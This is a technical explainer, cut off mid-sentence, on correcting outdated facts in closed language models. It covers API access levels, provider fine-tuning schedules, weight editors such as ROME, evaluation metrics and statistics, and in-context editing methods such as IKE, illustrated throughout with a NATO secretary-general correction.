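# Editing and correcting closed language models that cannot be fine-tuned

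## What outsiders can and cannot change in a closed model

The developer of a closed language model keeps its weights private and lets others use the model only over the internet. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are mostly closed. People who build on or study such models often need to replace an outdated fact or change a habit without changing anything else.

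The training data for OpenAI's 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o stops in October 2023. A researcher who asks it to name the secretary general of NATO can expect the answer Jens Stoltenberg, although Mark Rutte took over on 1 October 2024. The researcher can send the model any text, including the correct name, but has no access to the weights that produce the wrong one.

### What happens to the text

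The researcher's program accesses the model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's output. Each request names a model and carries a series of messages, usually starting with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's question. The provider's servers process these messages using the model's weights and send back an answer. This doesn't change the weights, so a correction in one request has no effect on the next unless the program sends it again.

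A model's context window is the text it can draw on during one request. Anthropic compares this to a working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from. Language models can use facts, instructions and patterns from that text straight away, an ability known as in-context learning. An in-context correction relies on this ability. The researcher adds a line to the system prompt stating that Rutte has led NATO since October 2024, and hopes that it outweighs the older association, which remains in the weights.

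Somebody has to store that line and attach it to every relevant request. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its feature that stores reusable prompts on its servers, and told developers to move the text into their own code.

The other way to correct a model is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on chosen examples and so changes its weights. The correction then doesn't have to be repeated in the prompt. Only the provider can run this training on a closed model, so outsiders can have it fine-tuned only if the provider sells that service.

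### What counts as an edit

Research on model editing, the attempt to change what a model says on one matter and nothing else, usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The NATO correction becomes

(NATO, secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg → Mark Rutte).

An edit keeps the subject and relation fixed and replaces the old object with a new one. Each edit has an edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. If an edit changes NATO's secretary general from Stoltenberg to Rutte, its scope includes "Who is NATO's secretary general?", "Who runs NATO?" and the same question in Turkish. The scope excludes "Who was NATO's secretary general in 2020?" because the answer is still Stoltenberg, and changing it to Rutte would introduce an error.

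The border is sometimes less clear. The answer to a question about the home country of NATO's secretary general changes from Norway to the Netherlands, even though the question names neither man. The answer to whether the secretary general was once a prime minister stays the same, since both men were. The triple also doesn't specify what Stoltenberg did next (he became Norway's finance minister in February 2025). Whoever defines the edit has to decide which of these consequences to include.

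Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an input $x$. Fine-tuning and weight editing replace $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$ and leave the input alone, giving $f_{\theta'}(x)$. An in-context correction keeps $\theta$ and places some text $c$ before the input, giving $f_\theta(c, x)$. Both approaches aim for an answer that fits the new object when $x$ is in scope and the original answer, $f_\theta(x)$, when it is not. Someone who can only send text to the model can use only in-context correction. One advantage of this approach is that the program can leave $c$ out of requests unrelated to NATO, and the model is then exactly as it was before.

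### Why weight editors need the weights

The best-known weight editors are ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, and its successor MEMIT. ROME treats one matrix $W$ in a middle layer of the network as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in as a key, and a vector $v$ that carries facts about the subject comes out as $Wk$. To make an edit, ROME first reads the key $k_*$ that the network computes at the last token of the subject's name (a token is a word or piece of a word). It then searches, by gradient descent, for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object. Finally it changes the matrix to

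$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the table now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and its inverse limits the change's effect on those keys, to disturb other facts as little as possible. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Both methods have to read activations inside the network, send gradients back through it and overwrite a matrix, none of which a closed model's text API allows.

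### Levels of access

Between bare text and the full weights there are two intermediate levels, and the level decides which corrections are possible at all.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Corrections it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's written answer | Facts, instructions and demonstrations (worked examples) in the prompt; a store of corrections that a program searches for each request; a second model that checks or rewrites the answer |
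| Text with log-probabilities | Also the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, often with a few runners-up | The same, with a finer measure of how far a correction moved the answer; choice among prompts or answers by score |
| Provider-run fine-tuning | A private version of the model under its own name | Training on chosen examples, with no control over which weights move |
| Full weights | The model itself | Everything above, plus ROME, MEMIT and any other change to the network's interior |

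Reading log-probabilities does not change the model, but it greatly reduces the number of requests needed to measure its behaviour. Suppose GPT-4o gives "Mark" a probability of 2 per cent as the first word of its answer, and a weak correction raises this to 5 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably from text alone would take several hundred answers under each condition, whereas log-probabilities show it as a change from −3.9 to −3.0 with one request per condition. The advantage is smaller for models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer, because the log-probability then depends on one particular run of reasoning, and another run may lead to a different answer.

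Access to log-probabilities varies by provider and by model. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not for its o-series reasoning models, Google returned them for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's API did not return them. OpenAI is about to remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API, so methods that relied on them there will need another model or provider. The safest way to check whether a newer model returns log-probabilities is to send a trial request to the exact version, with the exact reasoning settings, that the experiment will use.

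Provider-run fine-tuning lets customers change a model's weights without direct access to them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 example prompts with the desired answers, OpenAI updates the weights to make such answers more likely, and the customer receives the name of a new model to call. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Before anyone can use the new model, OpenAI tests it in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail in any of them. OpenAI's list of good uses includes classification, translation, fixed output formats and correcting failures to follow instructions, but not teaching the model new facts.

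Fine-tuning often trains only a small number of parameters. Microsoft's service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. LoRA freezes a large matrix and trains two thin ones whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The customer can set the number of passes through the examples, the batch size and the learning rate. To find out whether 50 examples about Rutte have also shifted the model's answers about the United Nations, the customer has to query the model.

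### What the providers still allow

Fine-tuning of closed models has become harder to get during 2026, and where it is still offered, the newest model that supports it is usually a generation behind the strongest.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each end on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions, so a customer who trains a GPT-4.1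 model on 5 January will have it for nine days.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. Customers cannot carry their trained weights over to it, and self-serve training of new ones will have closed eight days earlier. They will have to put whatever they taught the old model by example into prompts or into software around the new one.

Microsoft sells many of the same OpenAI models through its own platform, Foundry, and sets its own schedule for them. Under the schedule it had published by June 2026, existing fine-tuning customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027. They can run the fine-tuned models until October 2027, nine months after GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leave OpenAI's own API. For everyone else, training was to stop when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft has changed these dates before. In February, *Announcing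 extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, guaranteed training on GPT-4o only until the end of September.

Microsoft also offers approved customers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, a service that left preview in May (Microsoft, 2026). The customer supplies a way to score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks such as solving a puzzle, where many routes lead to a good result, but it is an indirect way to change a single fact, because the customer already has the exact answer. Foundry's list of tunable models also includes Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but their weights are public, so a researcher with enough hardware can edit them directly.

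Google has gone furthest in keeping fine-tuning open, but only on its cloud platform. Its API for individual developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. In August, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed two somewhat older models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as tunable with reinforcement learning. Requests to a tuned model cost one and a half times the base price. Three Gemini 4 models became generally available on the same platform in November, and their launch notes describe their capabilities at length but do not mention tuning.

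Anthropic offers the least. In April 2026 its documentation stated that the Claude API did not offer fine-tuning, and invited interested customers to ask their contact at the company. For a time, customers could fine-tune one Claude model through Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts other companies' models. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, on their own data, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS accepted no new fine-tuning jobs for the model in its US regions after 10 March 2026, and removed the model from those regions on 10 September.

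## Building the test before making the correction

A researcher who tells GPT-4o in its system prompt that Mark Rutte leads NATO will probably check the correction by asking who leads NATO. A right answer doesn't show whether the correction works for other wordings, or whether the model now names Rutte where it should still name Jens Stoltenberg. To find out, the researcher needs a longer list of questions and a record of the uncorrected model's answers to them. It is best to write the questions before the correction, because someone who has seen which wordings work will be tempted to fit the test to them.

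### Three sets of questions

Direct questions ask for the edited fact in the words of the correction, and paraphrases ask for it in other words. Out-of-scope questions are those whose answers the correction should not change.

| Set | Question | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is the secretary general of NATO? | Mark Rutte |
| Paraphrase | Who runs NATO? | Mark Rutte |
| Out of scope, near | Who was NATO's secretary general in 2020? | Jens Stoltenberg |
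| Out of scope, near | Who was prime minister of Norway in 2010? | Jens Stoltenberg |
| Out of scope, near | Who was secretary-general of the United Nations in 2020? | António Guterres |
| Out of scope, distant | What is the capital of Peru? | Lima |

Edit success is the share of direct questions for which the corrected model gives the new answer, and generality is the same share for paraphrases of those questions. Specificity is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answers do not change.

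Near neighbours are the hardest out-of-scope questions because they share a person, an office or an organisation with the correction. Hardly any correction will change the model's answer to an unrelated question, such as what the capital of Peru is, so a test full of such questions would show high specificity for almost any correction.

The two datasets that most papers on model editing use differ in how they test whether an edit has changed other facts. In zsRE, a set of questions and answers, each record pairs a fact and its paraphrase with an unrelated fact picked at random. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found this test not sensitive enough, and in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* they introduced CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each record replaces a true fact with a false one, so that a model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit, and includes two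 paraphrases and ten questions about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, one of these questions might be about the Louvre.

Meng and colleagues tested MEND, an editor that uses a second network to predict weight changes, on GPT-2 XL with both zsRE and CounterFact. On zsRE, specificity was 24.2 per cent without edits and 24.1 per cent with them, so MEND seemed harmless. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 78.1 to 37.9 per cent.

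CounterFact's method yields no neighbours for the NATO correction, since Stoltenberg was not secretary general of anything else. The researcher can instead change one element at a time (the year, the office or the organisation), as in the table. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made CounterFact harder by placing a statement of the edit before each neighbour question. An in-context correction already comes before each neighbour question, unless the program leaves it out.

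### Recording the uncorrected answers

Benchmarks supply a reference answer to each out-of-scope question, but the model may not have given that answer even before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions to an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Only about 33 per cent of its answers matched the dataset's. If the model gets one of the remaining questions wrong after an edit, the edit may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for measuring specificity by comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit, without an outside answer key.

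Testing a closed model before the correction means sending it every question and saving the full answer, the exact model name, the settings and the date. If the model already names Rutte in answer to an in-scope question, there is nothing to correct, and counting that question as a success would overstate how well the method works. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, kept only in-scope questions for which ChatGPT's original answer contained the old fact, and out-of-scope questions that it had answered without error. This left 500 direct questions, 500 paraphrases and 500 out-of-scope questions for each dataset.

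### The usual formula and what it misses

Let $o$ be the old answer, $o^*$ the new one and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the direct questions. Meng and colleagues compute edit success from the probabilities that the edited model gives to the two answers:

$$\text{edit success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[P(o^* \mid x_i) > P(o \mid x_i)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the new answer is more probable than the old one and 0 otherwise. Generality uses the same formula on paraphrases, and specificity uses it on neighbours with the inequality reversed. Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. On CounterFact, MEND scores 99.1, 65.4 and 37.9 per cent, which gives a harmonic mean of 57.9, compared with an ordinary average of 67.5.

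An API that returns only text gives no probabilities to compare. Access to log-probabilities doesn't fully solve this, because the API returns them for just a few tokens, and the old answer may not be among them. Even research on in-context correction relies on the formula. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the method for closed models but scores it with probabilities from open ones.

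Losing the formula matters less than one might expect, because it can count a correction as successful when users would see no improvement. Suppose a corrected model gives "Mark Rutte" a probability of 3 per cent, "Jens Stoltenberg" 2 per cent and other replies the remaining 95. The formula records a success because Rutte is more probable than Stoltenberg, although the model will hardly ever name Rutte.

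The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared the weight editor MEMIT with simply stating the new facts in the prompt, using CounterFact and the open model GPT-J. MEMIT scored higher on probabilities, by 87 to 79 per cent, but the prompt scored higher, by 51 to 46 per cent, when they searched the text the model wrote.

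Many papers use another shortcut called teacher forcing. The tester supplies the correct tokens one by one and checks only whether the model would have predicted the next one. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six weight editors this way, cutting the output to the length of the right answer, and average edit success was about 96 per cent. When the models wrote freely and another model graded the answers, the average fell to 39 per cent on the paper's own set of everyday questions. One editor, GRACE, dropped from 98 to 1 per cent on Llama 2, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added wrong ones. These figures are for weight editing, so they don't predict how well prompts work, but they are a good reason to score the text that users will read.

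### Measures that need only text

Song and colleagues devised four measures for models that return nothing but text, and used them to test postEdit, a method in which a second model rewrites the answer. Textual editing (TE) checks which names appear in the corrected answer $y$. Let $\text{ctn}(y, o)$ be 1 if $y$ contains $o$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{TE} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ctn}(y, o^*) + 1 - \text{ctn}(y, o)\big] & \text{in scope} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ctn}(y, o) + 1 - \text{ctn}(y, o^*)\big] & \text{out of scope} \end{cases}$$

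Suppose the corrected model answers "Who runs NATO?" with "Mark Rutte, who succeeded Jens Stoltenberg in October 2024." The answer contains the new name, so the first term is 1. It also contains the old name, so the rest is $1 - 1 = 0$. TE is therefore ½, although the answer is correct.

Semantic editing (SE) fixes this by checking what the answer entails instead of which words it contains. A separate language-inference model predicts whether the question and answer together entail the new fact and whether they entail the old one. The sentence about Rutte entails that he leads NATO but not that Stoltenberg still does, so SE should be 1 if the inference model classifies it correctly.

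For an out-of-scope question, $o$ has to be the correct answer to that question. In CounterFact, that answer is already the old object. For the United Nations question, the researcher must set $o$ to "António Guterres", or a correct answer will also score only ½.

The other two measures show whether the correction preserved the rest of the answer. For in-scope questions, both replace the old name in the original answer and the new name in the corrected one with the word "mask", then compare what remains. For out-of-scope questions, they compare the complete answers. Textual retention (TR) measures how many words the two texts share, using a standard score called ROUGE-1. Semantic retention (SR) compares their meaning, using a small model that turns sentences into vectors.

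If the original answer was "Jens Stoltenberg is the secretary general of NATO" and the corrected one is just "Mark Rutte", TE is 1. After masking, the answers have seven words and one word, with one in common. The shared word makes up all of the short answer (precision 1) and a seventh of the long one (recall 1/7), so TR is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{7}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{7}} = 0.25.$$

Whether such terseness is a fault depends on the application, but people seem to mind it. Song and colleagues had human raters score 300 answers. The editing measures alone correlated at 0.54 with the raters' overall scores, and adding the retention measures raised the correlation to 0.84.

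Searching for names works best on short answers. Pohl and colleagues describe an edit meant to make a model say that Alcide De Gasperi worked in Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, a few sentences later, that he was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. Such false matches were more common in answers longer than about 30 tokens.

A language model can grade the answers instead. Pohl and colleagues compared grading methods on 200 answers that people had also rated. Exact matching agreed with the people 88 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B agreed 90 to 96 per cent of the time, and the smaller Mistral-7B at most 76 per cent. A model used as a judge should therefore be checked against a hand-rated sample and kept the same throughout, because a change of judge can look like an effect of the correction.

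### Why the same prompt gives different answers

If the researcher sends 200 questions to GPT-4o twice, without any correction, some of the answers will probably differ. One cause is sampling, in which the server draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the server always takes the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time.

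A hosted model often gives different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies varying load, and hence varying batch size, as the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

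Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each prompt alone and then in a batch of 32 on small open models. In one test, the top token changed at only 0.19 per cent of steps, but small rates add up over a long answer. At 1 per cent per token, roughly the rate they measured in a coarser number format, an 80-token answer has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one change, if the changes are independent. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

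Most of these differences don't affect whether the answer is right. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on 25,282 test questions at temperature zero. Answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 1.3 per cent of the questions, and on up to 2.8 per cent when they used other hardware or serving software. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 percentage points. Reasoning models are less stable, and Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which the accuracy of these models varied by up to 9 per cent.

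Similar totals can hide many changes in individual verdicts. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Anthropic's Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. On three other sets of 18 or 20 problems it changed at most one verdict, so the instability was concentrated where the model was close to undecided.

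Whoever runs the server can remove the batch effect, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Customers of a closed model can't do this themselves. If the API accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, the seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

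Researchers can account for this by repeating runs. Two runs without the correction show how often answers change on their own, and a side effect has to change answers noticeably more often than that. Alternating corrected and uncorrected requests keeps a busy hour on the server from affecting only one condition. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so five answers to each of 200 questions still give a sample of 200. The researcher can take the majority verdict for each question in each condition before comparing the two.

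### Testing for side effects

Suppose the uncorrected model answers 190 of 200 out-of-scope questions correctly, and the corrected model answers 176 correctly. The drop is 7 percentage points, but whether it could be due to chance depends on how the two models' answers compare on each question.

| | Right with the correction | Wrong with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 172 | 18 (broken) |
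| Wrong without it | 4 (repaired) | 6 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 questions whose verdict changed. If the correction had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these would be as likely to be a break as a repair, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact two-sided test asks how often 22 tosses would split 18 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction:

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{22}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} = \frac{2 \times 9{,}109}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.004$$

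Such a split would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so the side effect is probably real. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss is about 2.5 to 11.5 points.

Pairing helps because both conditions use the same easy and hard questions, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes in using the test to compare two models. Treating the totals here as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.012. If the correction had broken 14 questions and repaired none, the totals would be the same, but the paired test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. Five breaks and no repairs give p = 0.06, so a test as small as 20 neighbour questions can easily miss a correction that spoils a tenth of them.

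Random variation between runs doesn't bias the test as long as it turns right answers wrong as often as it turns wrong answers right. But if the researcher keeps only the questions that the model first answered correctly and uses those same answers as the baseline, variation can only turn right answers wrong, and even an unchanged model will seem to get worse. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the questions from one run and taking the baseline from a new one.

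Trying several versions of a correction also raises the chance of a false positive. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* adjusts its p-values for 40 comparisons using Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. A smallest p-value of 0.004 would pass with ten versions of the NATO line, where the limit is 0.005, but not with 40, where it is 0.00125.

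## Correcting a single fact through the prompt

The simplest in-context correction is to state the new fact in a sentence before the question: "The secretary general of NATO is Mark Rutte. Who runs NATO?" Recent models nearly always give the new answer. The added sentence can also change answers that should stay the same, and most research on in-context correction since 2023 has aimed to prevent this.

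### Stating the new fact

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested the method on closed models in May 2026, using 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset that mostly asks about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the real director is Gus Trikonis). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. Even on the 150 subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, all three models gave the false answer at least 97 per cent of the time.

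All three models now have successors. The test was also easier than it looks, because the models answered only 46 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without the false sentence. On many questions, they had no correct answer for it to displace.

The sentence should come before the model first answers the question. When Jeripity Venkata let the models answer first and introduced the false sentence in the next message, Claude switched to it 85.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent. Repeating the sentence doesn't seem to help. When Wang and colleagues stated the edit two, four and eight times in a longer prompt, edit success was 79.3, 76.7 and 78.3 per cent.

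Jeripity Venkata asked only the question that the sentence answered, so the results don't measure specificity. On open models, the method fails on specificity. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) used CounterFact to test the bare statement on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. Edit success was at least 99.8 per cent and generality about 90 per cent. Specificity was between 37 and 49 per cent, compared with 86 to 89 per cent without the correction.

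One CounterFact record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English and includes a test question about Montesquieu's native language. A model with this edit in its prompt often gives "English" a higher probability than "French" for Montesquieu too. In the NATO case, the equivalent error would be to name Rutte as secretary-general of the United Nations.

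### How IKE builds a prompt

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context knowledge editing, or IKE, as a way to edit models whose weights are inaccessible. IKE adds demonstrations to the prompt that show when a new fact applies and when it does not. Each demonstration contains a new fact, a prompt and the right completion. Copy demonstrations repeat the new fact word for word. Update demonstrations reword it but still end in the new answer. Retain demonstrations concern something the edit should not affect and end in the original answer.

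A short prompt for the NATO correction, with one demonstration of each kind, could look like this:

```
New fact: The managing director of the IMF is Kristalina Georgieva.
Prompt: The managing director of the IMF is Kristalina Georgieva.

New fact: The president of the World Bank is Ajay Banga.
Prompt: The person who runs the World Bank is Ajay Banga.

New fact: The president of the European Council is António Costa.
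Prompt: In 2020, the president of the European Council was Charles Michel.

New fact: The secretary general of NATO is Mark Rutte.
Prompt: The person who runs NATO is
```

The model completes the last line. If that line were "In 2020, the secretary general of NATO was", the European Council demonstration would suggest ignoring the new fact. Most of the models Zheng and colleagues tested continue whatever text they receive, so an unfinished line is enough. A chat model may also need an instruction to complete the line.

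The full method uses 32 demonstrations: 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain. They come from the CounterFact records that Zheng and colleagues did not use for testing, about 19,900 in all, and the program chooses them afresh for each edit:

1. A small sentence encoder turns the new fact, with its old and new answers, into a vector $e_f$.
2. The encoder does the same for every record in the pool, giving vectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$
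3. The program measures how similar each record is to the new fact by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(e_i, e_f) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_f}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_f \rVert}$$

4. It takes the 32 records with the highest values and places them in rising order, so that the most similar one stands right before the new fact. It also spreads the three kinds as evenly as possible through the prompt.

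### The 2023 results

Zheng and colleagues tested IKE on 2,000 CounterFact records. Their main model was GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and their largest was Meta's OPT-175B. Both models are open and long outdated, but later work still starts from these figures.

| Model | Correction | Edit success (%) | Generality (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
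| GPT-J | Bare statement | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME (weight editor) | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| OPT-175B | None | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| OPT-175B | Bare statement | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B | IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

On GPT-J, IKE scored close to ROME without changing any weights. On OPT-175B, IKE's specificity was within two points of the uncorrected model's. All these scores are based on the models' probabilities, not their written answers.

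CounterFact's neighbour questions are all about other subjects. Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the new answer became likely for other relations of the same subject. They counted a failure when the new answer's probability for the edited relation was less than 1.1 times its average probability for the others. ROME failed on 24.1 per cent of the records, IKE on 1.7 per cent and the bare statement on 1.0 per cent. So most of the errors the bare statement causes are about other subjects. A line about Rutte is more likely to make the model answer wrongly when asked who runs the United Nations than when asked where NATO has its headquarters.

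Corrections in a prompt can also keep a fact's history. In another test, Zheng and colleagues gave the model a series of dated facts, such as the US president in 2010 (Obama), 2017 (Trump) and 2021 (Biden), then asked about the oldest. With IKE, the oldest answer kept 88 per cent of the probability it had when it was the only edit. With ROME it kept 0.08 per cent, because each change to the weights overwrote the last. This is a good reason to put the date in the NATO line, though the test did not include the bare statement.

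IKE's specificity score on CounterFact may be too high. In the complete IKE prompt that Youssef and colleagues print for the Darrieux record, two retain demonstrations end with "The native language of Montesquieu is French". According to Zheng and colleagues, Montesquieu's native language is also the subject of one of that record's neighbour questions, so the model could copy the answer from its prompt.

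Another problem is that the encoder sees the old answer, so it tends to retrieve records that share it. Most of the 16 retain demonstrations in the Darrieux prompt end in "French", which is also the answer to every neighbour question. A model that has learned only to answer "French" for anyone but Darrieux would therefore get those questions right.

One of the paper's results fits this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random instead of by similarity, specificity fell from 77.0 to 45.0 per cent. The drop may only mean that random examples are less helpful, but they also seldom contain the answer to the neighbour questions. Anyone who writes retain demonstrations for a correction should keep them out of the test set and vary their answers.

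### Why edit success and specificity conflict

Zheng and colleagues removed each kind of demonstration in turn and tested GPT-J again.

| Demonstrations | Edit success (%) | Generality (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without copy | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without update | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Without retain | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

Without retain demonstrations, specificity was far worse than with no demonstrations at all (37.9 per cent). Every remaining example ended in the new answer, so the pattern in the prompt was to give the new answer whatever the question. Removing the update demonstrations instead made the model keep more of its old answers, including many answers to paraphrases that it should have changed.

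Edit success stayed at 100 per cent throughout, so on GPT-J the retain demonstrations reduced generality somewhat but never prevented the edit. On newer models they sometimes prevent it. Wang and colleagues describe an edit that changes the language of the Russian animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. With IKE's usual mixture of demonstrations, the model still answered "Russian" for Ivanov-Vano, and also for Vladimir Smirnov, whose language should not change. Without the retain demonstrations, it answered "French" for both men. It answered correctly for both when the prompt interleaved all three kinds of demonstration in a different order.

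The conflict is not absolute, because some retain demonstrations do no good. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, ranked IKE's 16 retain demonstrations by usefulness and kept the more useful half. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, edit success rose from 76 to 86 per cent, generality from 67 to 71 per cent, and specificity slightly, from 76 to 78 per cent.

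Nafee and colleagues report an edit success of 76 per cent, well below the 100 per cent that Youssef and colleagues report for IKE on Llama 3 8B. The models differ a little, but the difference in measures probably explains more of the gap. Youssef and colleagues compare two probabilities, whereas Nafee and colleagues count how often the model outputs the new answer.

### Learning which demonstrations to include

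IKE picks demonstrations that resemble the new fact, but these may not help. Two later methods keep the language model frozen and train a small program, the retriever, by trial and error to choose the demonstrations.

Nafee and colleagues call their method DR-IKE. It keeps IKE's copy and update demonstrations and chooses only among the retain ones. The retriever gives each candidate a probability, and the program adds candidates to the prompt one at a time, starting with the most probable. After each addition it asks the language model the direct question. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $o^*$ the new one, the reward is

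$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = o^* \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training makes the retriever more likely to choose candidates that earned +1 and less likely to choose those that earned −1. A candidate's probability must also exceed a threshold. Whenever an added demonstration turns a right answer into a wrong one, the threshold goes up, and later prompts become shorter.

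After training on 300 edits, DR-IKE used about three retain demonstrations per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, instead of 16. Edit success rose to 89 per cent and generality to 81 per cent, but specificity fell to 66 per cent, ten points below IKE's. Specificity fell because the reward depends only on the direct question, so it does not penalise the retriever for dropping demonstrations that protect neighbouring facts.

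MO-IKE, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, adds the missing penalties. Its retriever builds the prompt step by step from all three kinds of demonstration, in any order, and also decides when to stop. The program then asks the language model a direct question, a paraphrase and a neighbour question. The reward is

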